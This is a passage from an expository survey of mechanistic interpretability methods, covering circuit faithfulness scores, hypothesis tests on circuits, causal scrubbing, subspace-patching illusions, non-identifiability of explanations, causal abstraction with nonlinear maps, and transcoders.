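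The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences across prompts before dividing the circuit's by the model's, or divide first. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4, averaging first gives $3.4/4.1$, or 83%. Dividing first gives 75% and 400%, which average 238%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by dividing first, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. An average near 90% is therefore possible even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many prompts, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

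Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit must also compute that to pass. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies this information. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and that asking for the best circuit for a set of prompts makes no sense without specifying the test. I find this convincing for the choice of replacement value, but it doesn't account for the variation between prompts, which remains when the method is fixed.

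### Formal tests on six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is still statistically related to the full model's. If it is, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.

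The minimality test needs a baseline for the effect of removing an unnecessary edge. The team set this baseline by adding random paths to the circuit and measuring the effect of removing an edge from them. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than expected from the baseline.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had written into the weights of small transformers, and to four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

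| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The two discovered circuits that passed any of the tests come from toy transformers, and the other two come from GPT-2 small. The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with the earlier finding that every head in the indirect object circuit contributes at least 1%, because some of a useful head's connections can be unnecessary.

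These tests are demanding. A circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail the equivalence test, although most people would call it a good approximation. Passing the independence test means only that the test found no relation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it misses one. They also ran easier tests, in which all four discovered circuits did better than random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. So the discovered circuits do identify something distinctive about the model, even if they omit parts of the mechanism and include parts that don't belong to it.

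On these same two tasks, removing the entire model by patching in activations from altered prompts did less harm than removing only the circuit. This effect disappeared with zero ablation, which sets the activations to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far show whether a set of components is sufficient or necessary, but they provide little evidence about whether the labels on those components are right. A head labeled a duplicate token detector could do something else, and the circuit's faithfulness score would be the same.

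Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, tests the labels as well. The hypothesis has to state which components matter and what each one computes. This implies that many activations are interchangeable, because if a component only checks whether a number exceeds 3, its activation on 5 should do as well as its activation on 8. The algorithm makes all such replacements at once:

1. Draw an input at random.
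2. Starting from the output, take each component that the hypothesis calls important, and draw another input on which the component's claimed value is the same.
3. Compute the component's activation from that new input, treating the earlier components that feed it in the same way.
4. Give components that the hypothesis calls unimportant their activations on random inputs.
5. Record the model's loss, and repeat until the average is stable.

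Suppose the inputs are three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, D outputs whether either check succeeded, and the third number doesn't matter. For the input $(5,6,7)$, D should output "yes". The algorithm draws another input with the same answer, say $(2,9,1)$. Here A's check fails and B's succeeds, so A's activation can come from any input whose first number is 3 or less, such as $(1,4,8)$, and B's from any input whose second number exceeds 3, such as $(7,5,0)$. D now combines activations from two inputs unrelated to the original $(5,6,7)$. If the hypothesis is right, the model's output should still be correct.

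The score places the scrubbed model's loss on a scale:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's ordinary loss and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned.

Redwood Research first tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The team believed that some attention heads checked whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal, and that another head checked that no parenthesis closed before it opened. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance when they added one claim about how the heads did this, 84% when they added a different claim, and 72% when they added both. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

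The second case was induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The usual account is that one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head attends to tokens whose mark matches the current token. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35%. The team raised this to 86% by adding details, such as that the match can involve three consecutive tokens. Without testing the labels, they might well have accepted the simple account.

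A hypothesis can score high and still be wrong. Like the prediction tests on labels, the algorithm can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis may also score too high because it leaves something out. Negative name movers reduce performance on sentences where the name movers are right, so a hypothesis that omits the negative heads, and therefore scrambles them, may recover more performance than it should.

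In a later review, one author wrote that the main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the group to stop working on interpretability a few months afterwards. The author described the results for the indirect object circuit as mediocre and suggested that others avoided the method partly because it makes explanations look bad. A commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, and that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up when tested with it.

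### A direction the network never used

Researchers often want to patch a single direction in a component's activations rather than the whole component, since a network may store a feature as a direction. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues showed that this method can find a direction that plays no part in the network's normal computation.

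Consider a layer with two coordinates. The first tracks the concept and is 1 or $-1$, but no later layer reads it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every normal input. The source activation is $(1,0)$, the base activation is $(-1,0)$, and the direction to patch is $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. Patching replaces the base's component along $v$ with the source's:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v .$$

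The two dot products are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so their difference is $\sqrt2$, and

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has in normal use, and the output changes. The direction correlates with the concept only because of its first coordinate and affects the output only because of its second. If information about the concept reaches the output in the intact network, it does so by some other path.

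Two checks expose the problem. Removing the disconnected part of $v$ leaves $(0,1)$, and patching along that direction does not change the output, because the source and base are both 0 along it. Patching the whole layer turns $(-1,0)$ into $(1,0)$, which also does not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched two places for a direction that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second. The first was the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the task. That MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect the rest of the network. The second was the residual stream just after that layer, which the relevant signal has to pass through. The table shows how far each patch reduced the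 logit difference. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the team patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the part of the direction that no later component reads, and patching the whole layer slightly improves the model's performance. The residual stream direction passes both checks. No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so for this direction the team removed the part that the name movers don't read. The residual stream direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.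 This is the paper's success case, and it relied on an earlier circuit analysis to find where to look.

The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, with a stronger effect than the original. By the standard of the random-network controls, finding such a direction is therefore not evidence that the MLP learned anything about names.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. They learned directions that made the model put one landmark in another's city, but the effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. They also showed that a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to one layer's weights, is nearly equivalent to such an intervention. This may explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

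### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended distributed alignment search, which several of them had developed. They reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions reflect how networks really represent information. They see no reason to expect a network's activations to avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well have a disconnected part.

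Their main example is a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden units $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal, so $(0,0,1)$ should be a good direction. Removing its disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along the full direction gives the correct output of 5. Patching with the remainder gives only 1.8, so the check appears to reject a direction that both sides accept.

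That result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which gives $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, and the output is 5 again. Rescaling doesn't make the check look worse, although Wu and colleagues expected it to. But the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also passes the check, because with only one output number, every direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder. This network is too small to establish whether the check works, though the check does separate directions in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 output dimensions.

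Wu and colleagues' other objection is that the effect is too small. The MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that moving the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would reduce the logit difference by about 50% without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that networks often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this effect would together flip the answer.

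Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiment, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups therefore find that the position of the name is readable and usable in the residual stream and hardly at all in the MLP. They also both recommend, in different terms, that researchers should not accept a direction just because patching it has some of the expected effect. This recommendation matters more than their dispute over the word. For the factual experiments, Wu and colleagues add that learning a direction from a single pair of facts is a poor use of the method, because that direction would probably not work for any other pair.

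Their experiments also suggest that the information is spread over more heads than the original circuit includes. No single head in layer 8 gave an accuracy above 0% on its own, and the two heads that Wang and colleagues had singled out in that layer gave less than 20% together.

### New inputs and repeated runs

Most of these studies found and tested a circuit on the same narrow kind of sentence. Later work has asked whether a circuit still holds on different inputs, and whether repeating the search finds the same circuit. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that causal explanations often don't hold on different inputs, since an intervention may work on some inputs but not on similar ones. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the indirect object circuit can fail systematically on certain kinds of harmless inputs.

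Circuit searches are also unstable. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and one popular search method finds markedly different circuits when the prompts are paraphrased. Some of that instability may come from the model itself. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines a measure of how consistent a model's circuits are and reports that it tracks several aspects of how well the model generalizes. If so, an unstable circuit could be a sign that the model has no single method for the task.

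Different circuits may instead describe the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a model that has seen the tokens A B C D must answer D when A B C appears again. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common the tokens were, and added a fifth, mixed condition. They then used an automated search that removes the connections whose absence changes the output least. They ran it three times per condition on each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

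The circuits for different bands had different connections, but a circuit found on one band worked on the others. Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, and repeated runs on the same band also found different connections. Yet connections that appeared in only one band's circuits helped on all bands. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the behaviour intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization". When a model has redundant routes, the search keeps only some of them, and small differences in the data can determine which ones.

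A test may find no difference because it is too weak to detect one. To check this, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same analysis detected the difference in these models. It could still have missed very small effects in the copying task, or specialization inside a component, since the circuits consist only of connections between whole heads and MLPs.

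The study also found that a common way of testing circuits can inflate their scores. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of a head's 30. This raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A nearly perfect score may therefore come mostly from connections outside the circuit.

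Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. This gives a more stable circuit, but if many sets of connections perform equally well, stability doesn't show that the circuit is the mechanism. Exhaustive searches in toy networks have also found multiple whole explanations that fit equally well, including some that contradict each other.

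## Why incompatible explanations can pass the same test

Passing a test supports an explanation only if rival explanations would fail it. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data allow only one value for it. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term, calling an explanation identifiable if the evidence rules out every other explanation of the same kind. Even for a network with two hidden units, more than one explanation can fit the evidence.

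### Two units that do the same job

The network's input $x$ is 0 or 1. Both hidden units copy it, and the output $y$ is 1 if their sum is at least 1:

$$h_1 = h_2 = x, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_1 + h_2 \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In ordinary use, the units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are either both on or both off. Someone who only records activations never sees what the network does when only one is on, so four rules fit the recordings: $y$ copies $h_1$, $y$ copies $h_2$, $y$ is on only when both are on, or $y$ is on when at least one is on.

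Setting either unit to 0 leaves the output unchanged, because the other unit still carries $x$. A researcher who believes that only $h_1$ matters can ablate $h_2$, see no change and count this as a success. A colleague who believes that only $h_2$ matters can get the same result by ablating $h_1$. Their explanations contradict each other, but both pass the standard faithfulness test for circuits.

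A different intervention separates them. Set $x=0$, so that both units are off, and force one of them to 1.

| | $y$ when $h_1$ is forced to 1 | $y$ when $h_2$ is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by "only $h_1$ matters" | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted by "only $h_2$ matters" | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted by "either suffices" | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |

(Each researcher could also have refuted their own explanation by ablating the unit they believed in, but the faithfulness test doesn't include this step.)

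When several causes are each enough to produce an effect, philosophers call the effect overdetermined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through an equivalent network and draws two general lessons from it. A preference for small circuits can't choose between $h_1$ and $h_2$, because swapping the two units leaves the network exactly as it was. And richer interventions can only narrow the field. If $Z(Q)$ is the set of explanations that answer every question in $Q$ correctly, then

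$$Q \subseteq Q' \quad\Rightarrow\quad Z(Q') \subseteq Z(Q).$$

Neuroscientists have used the same strategy on brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements and has one half in each hemisphere. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. This difference supported the explanation that either half can maintain the plan and restore the other.

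In the two-unit network, the interventions to try are obvious. But a large network may have redundant routes that operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

### Earlier disputes of the same kind

Researchers ran into this problem before they studied circuits. An attention head gives each token a weight, and many people took these weights to show which words mattered. In 2019, Jain and Wallace replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and left its predictions almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that an explanation isn't wrong just because another one exists. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, whereas a trained model has to produce the attention weights for all inputs by one procedure.

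*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) altered inputs so that the saliency map changed arbitrarily while the prediction stayed the same. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that no method of assigning credit to parts of the input can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

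Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for an exhaustive search. They trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers to compute logic gates such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways, which correspond to how researchers approach larger models:

- Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork on its own and kept those that computed XOR without error. For each one, they listed all the ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron that agreed with the neurons' activations.
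- Starting from algorithms, they took a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They accepted a match only if the interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

One network with three neurons in each hidden layer had 85 perfect circuits. These circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. When the team started from algorithms instead, they tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

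These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. For a second network, Méloux and colleagues printed some of the explanations in full. In half of the 24 readings of one circuit, a certain neuron computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1), and in the other half it computes NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0). The printed thresholds show that the neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. Counting activations above a threshold as 1 gives NAND if the threshold is between the two lower levels and NOR if it is between the two upper levels. Describing the neuron with three levels instead of two would avoid the choice between NAND and NOR.

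The team tried 56 formulas for XOR on this second network, and four matched. Two of them were

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \quad\text{and}\quad \lnot\big((A \land B) \lor \lnot(A \lor B)\big).$$

These two use the same neurons in the same way, except that 0 and 1 have swapped meanings in the intermediate steps, so they are arguably one algorithm. But either of two neurons can serve as $A \lor B$ in the first formula. This is the same ambiguity as between $h_1$ and $h_2$, and relabelling cannot remove it.

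Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. The circuit count is a lower bound, because the team had to skip the denser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the algorithm search. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Training to a lower error made little difference.

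Some networks with random weights happened to compute a gate, and these also had several explanations, so the ambiguity can arise without training. Unlike computational nulls such as the random BERT, these networks do compute the gate, and an explanation of how they do it could be true.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models. As a step towards larger networks, they trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to each of these.

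*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a selected group of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative working subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This gives some hope that identifiability is a matter of degree, though the search covered only preselected neurons.

How much the alternatives disagree also matters. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared had different connections but were interchangeable in use. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in a circuit analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. The study focuses on explanations filed with a regulator, where another equally defensible analysis could have led to a different filing.

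### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In the searches above, each step of an algorithm had to correspond to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows directions, by rotating a layer's activations before patching some of the new coordinates. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, allows any reversible map, not only a rotation. A researcher can apply the map to the activations, replace some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input, and map the result back.

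The freedom to choose a flexible map can make a test worthless. Suppose a network computes $a$ XOR $b$ correctly, and the four possible inputs produce four different points in a layer with two neurons. A flexible enough map can move those four points anywhere.

| The map sends the point for $(a,b)$ to | After patching the first coordinate from $(a',b')$ | The network then outputs |
|---|---|---|
| $(a,\ b)$ | $(a',\ b)$ | $a'$ XOR $b$ |
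| $(a \text{ XOR } b,\ b)$ | $(a' \text{ XOR } b',\ b)$ | $a'$ XOR $b'$ |

In each row, the patched coordinates belong to one of the four original points, so the rest of the network processes them as it would an ordinary input and gives the correct output. The first map matches an algorithm that stores $a$ and computes the XOR later, while the second matches one that has already computed the XOR by this layer. Both score 100% wherever the four points lie. As with the dog-head probe, the researcher's tool produced the match. If the two neurons copied $a$ and $b$, a rotation could produce the first arrangement but not the second.

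Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If the map can be any reversible function on each layer, then any algorithm for a task matches any network under every interchange intervention, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
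3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

The second assumption means that no layer loses information about the input, so a map can in principle recover the input. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, this almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third assumption can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

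A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. In one task, a small network receives four short vectors and has to answer true if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is. Where the network seemed to keep information about these equalities depended on the choice of map. With linear maps, algorithms that compute the equalities became much harder to match in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even networks with random weights reached more than 80%. A third algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too small.

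The other main experiment used the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialized models of every size. They also matched it, less well, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network succeeds at the task.

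The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, whereas a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. These scores fit the intuition that linear maps find what the model has learned while nonlinear maps learn the task themselves, which Sutter and colleagues share but could not justify formally. However, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

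A better check is to test the map on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees nothing about unseen inputs, so this rules out at least some of the explanations it permits. When the team trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. We would expect this if the map had memorised its training sentences, since a map that had found the model's own variable for word order should have worked with any names.

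*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if the maps between them are unconstrained. It connects this result to Putnam and Searle, who argued decades earlier that simple definitions of how a physical system runs a program are trivially easy to satisfy. Philosophers had presumed that stricter requirements, such as causal ones, would solve the problem. Interchange interventions are a causal requirement, but they don't solve it unless something also limits the map.

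Restricting researchers to linear maps only partly solves the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that pure rotations were too limited for some tasks, and that more general linear maps could imitate the proposed variable by linking causally unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards: giving each variable a separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once, which can expose interactions that tests on single variables miss.

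### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the field's problems into four failure modes.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The data are too few or too noisy, or the analysis omits a statistical correction | A correlation that looks significant because nobody corrected for hundreds of tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A single direction for the days of the week, which some models store as a circle |
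| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Only $h_1$ matters" and "only $h_2$ matters" |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The study measures something other than what it reports | A probe can read "dog head" from a layer, and the researcher reports that the layer computes it |

More data and proper corrections reduce estimation error, but they would not break the tie in the two-unit network, even with a million more ablations of the same kind. Misspecification and non-identifiability call for opposite remedies, because a wider class of explanations is more likely to contain one that fits but also more likely to contain several. Sutter and colleagues' dilemma about nonlinear maps is an example.

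To make such choices visible, the framework treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network $N$. The researcher declares in advance which questions count and how often each comes up (a distribution $\mu$), which explanations are allowed, and how to score a wrong answer (a function $D$). If $q(N)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, the expected error is

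$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\,\big].$$

The best explanation in a class of candidates is the one with the lowest error. If that error is still high, the class is misspecified. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the explanation isn't identifiable.

In the two-unit network, suppose $x$ is 1 half the time and $D$ is 1 when an explanation predicts the wrong output and 0 otherwise. If every question concerns the network's output in normal use, the explanations "only $h_1$", "only $h_2$" and "either suffices" all have an error of 0. Now suppose half the questions concern normal use, a quarter concern the output when $h_1$ is forced to 1, and a quarter concern the output when $h_2$ is forced to 1. "Only $h_1$" is wrong when $h_2$ is forced to 1 and $x=0$, so its error is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$. By symmetry, "only $h_2$" also has an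 error of $\tfrac18$, while "either suffices" still has an error of 0.

Many existing tests fit this form. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is $1-L(e)$ when the questions are interchange interventions, all equally likely. If explanations tie, researchers using the framework are supposed to report all of them. They can still pick questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers can at least see which questions they picked.

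### Whether there is one true algorithm

Realists reply that a network implements a particular algorithm, whether or not current tests can find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the ideal account of this algorithm the network's "ur-explanation". They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching outputs is not enough.

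Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism to argue that the ur-explanation is unique. According to that argument, successful theories are probably close to the truth, because otherwise their predictions would succeed only by a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this to networks, arguing that they generalise too well for their internal structure to be unrelated to the world. They then argue that an explanation of a network is probably close to the ur-explanation if it accurately predicts the activations at every layer and its representations hold up under causal interventions.

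The argument works well against explanations that are badly wrong, but it has much less force against close rivals. "Only $h_1$ matters" predicts the network's output on every input because $h_2$ is a copy of $h_1$, so its success is no miracle. Matching activations layer by layer doesn't distinguish the four rules from the start of the example either, since $h_1=h_2=x$ and $y=x$ under all of them in ordinary use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the causal structure to match, which would identify the correct rule, but only if the researcher tries the right interventions.

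Realism can still be true even when incompatible explanations pass the same test. The two-unit network follows one rule, which anyone can read from its definition, and forcing the units on was enough to recover that rule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reasonably points out that realists have even more reason than others to care about identifiability, because they are looking for the true algorithm and need evidence that singles it out.

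### Simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they choose between them partly by explanatory virtues such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed such criteria for mechanistic interpretability. The criteria are most useful for judging the elaborate maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. An explanation that needs an eight-layer network to translate between the model and a one-variable algorithm is not simple, and the translation needs at least as much scrutiny as the model.

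But simplicity can't always decide between explanations, as the symmetry between $h_1$ and $h_2$ shows, and it can favor the wrong one. A researcher who ran only the faithfulness test and then chose the simplest explanation would choose a one-unit explanation over the correct one, "either suffices". Méloux and colleagues also found that sparsity could not single out an explanation in their networks, and they ask whether one additional node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. A preference for linear maps would hide any variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity a better fit justifies.

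### Claims that match the evidence

Researchers can also respond by making weaker claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to match each claim to one of three levels of causal evidence, and illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | What the researcher finds | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer |
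| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked for that prompt |

None of these supports the claim that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. Because they judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely, they call these mismatches potential gaps and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

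They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a single activation changed, which no one can do with a patient or an economy. It is still unclear which other parts of the network to hold fixed during the rerun. When McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer, later layers made up for much of the damage, so the measured effect depended on whether those layers were free to change.

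Hu and colleagues also want researchers to name the operation that a component supposedly performs, and to work out which downstream quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. This would catch some faulty explanations that an overall score misses, because two explanations can predict the same change in the output but different changes between the component and the output.

More modest claims remove the contradiction in the two-unit network. "$h_1$ is sufficient" and "$h_2$ is sufficient" are both true, and they conflict only if each unit is claimed to be the only sufficient one. But the modest claims are less useful. A safety team that knew only that $h_1$ was sufficient for a dangerous behaviour might delete $h_1$ and expect the behaviour to stop, but $h_2$ would keep it going.

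## Explanations of a replacement model

When researchers can't understand a network's own parts, they sometimes train a more readable network to imitate it and explain the imitation instead. Such an explanation applies to the original only if both networks compute their outputs in the same way. Matching outputs are weak evidence of this, since several incompatible rules fitted the outputs of the two-unit network above.

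### Predicting what a layer does

Most replacement models for language models use transcoders. An MLP block reads a vector $x$ from the residual stream and adds a vector $y$ to it. A sparse autoencoder takes one activation vector and rebuilds the same vector, whereas a transcoder takes $x$ and predicts $y$:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,a .$$

Training reduces the error $\|y-\hat y\|^2$ and, as with a sparse autoencoder, penalises activity so that few entries of $a$ are above zero at once. Researchers call the entries of $a$ the transcoder's features.

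Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits. A sparse autoencoder feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing its influence through an MLP requires accounting for all of them. A transcoder replaces those neurons. One transcoder feature affects the input of a later one only through multiplications and additions for a given attention pattern, so a single number describes the connection, much like a weight between two curve detectors. Transcoder features are also fairly easy to label. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders with an added linear shortcut from input to output gave a better trade-off than sparse autoencoders between readable features and damage to the model's predictions.

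A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain, whereas a transcoder models how the network computes $y$ from $x$. Olah later wrote that he had underappreciated how radical this change was. A transcoder can have readable features and a low error and still compute $y$ by a different mechanism from the network's. The divergence is limited because each transcoder has to match the layer's real output after a single nonlinear step, but Olah built a toy case in which the mechanisms do diverge.

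### A feature that memorises one input

The layer in the toy case computes the absolute value of each coordinate, using two ReLU units per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either 0 or a random number between $-1$ and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear over and over, and the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

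$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

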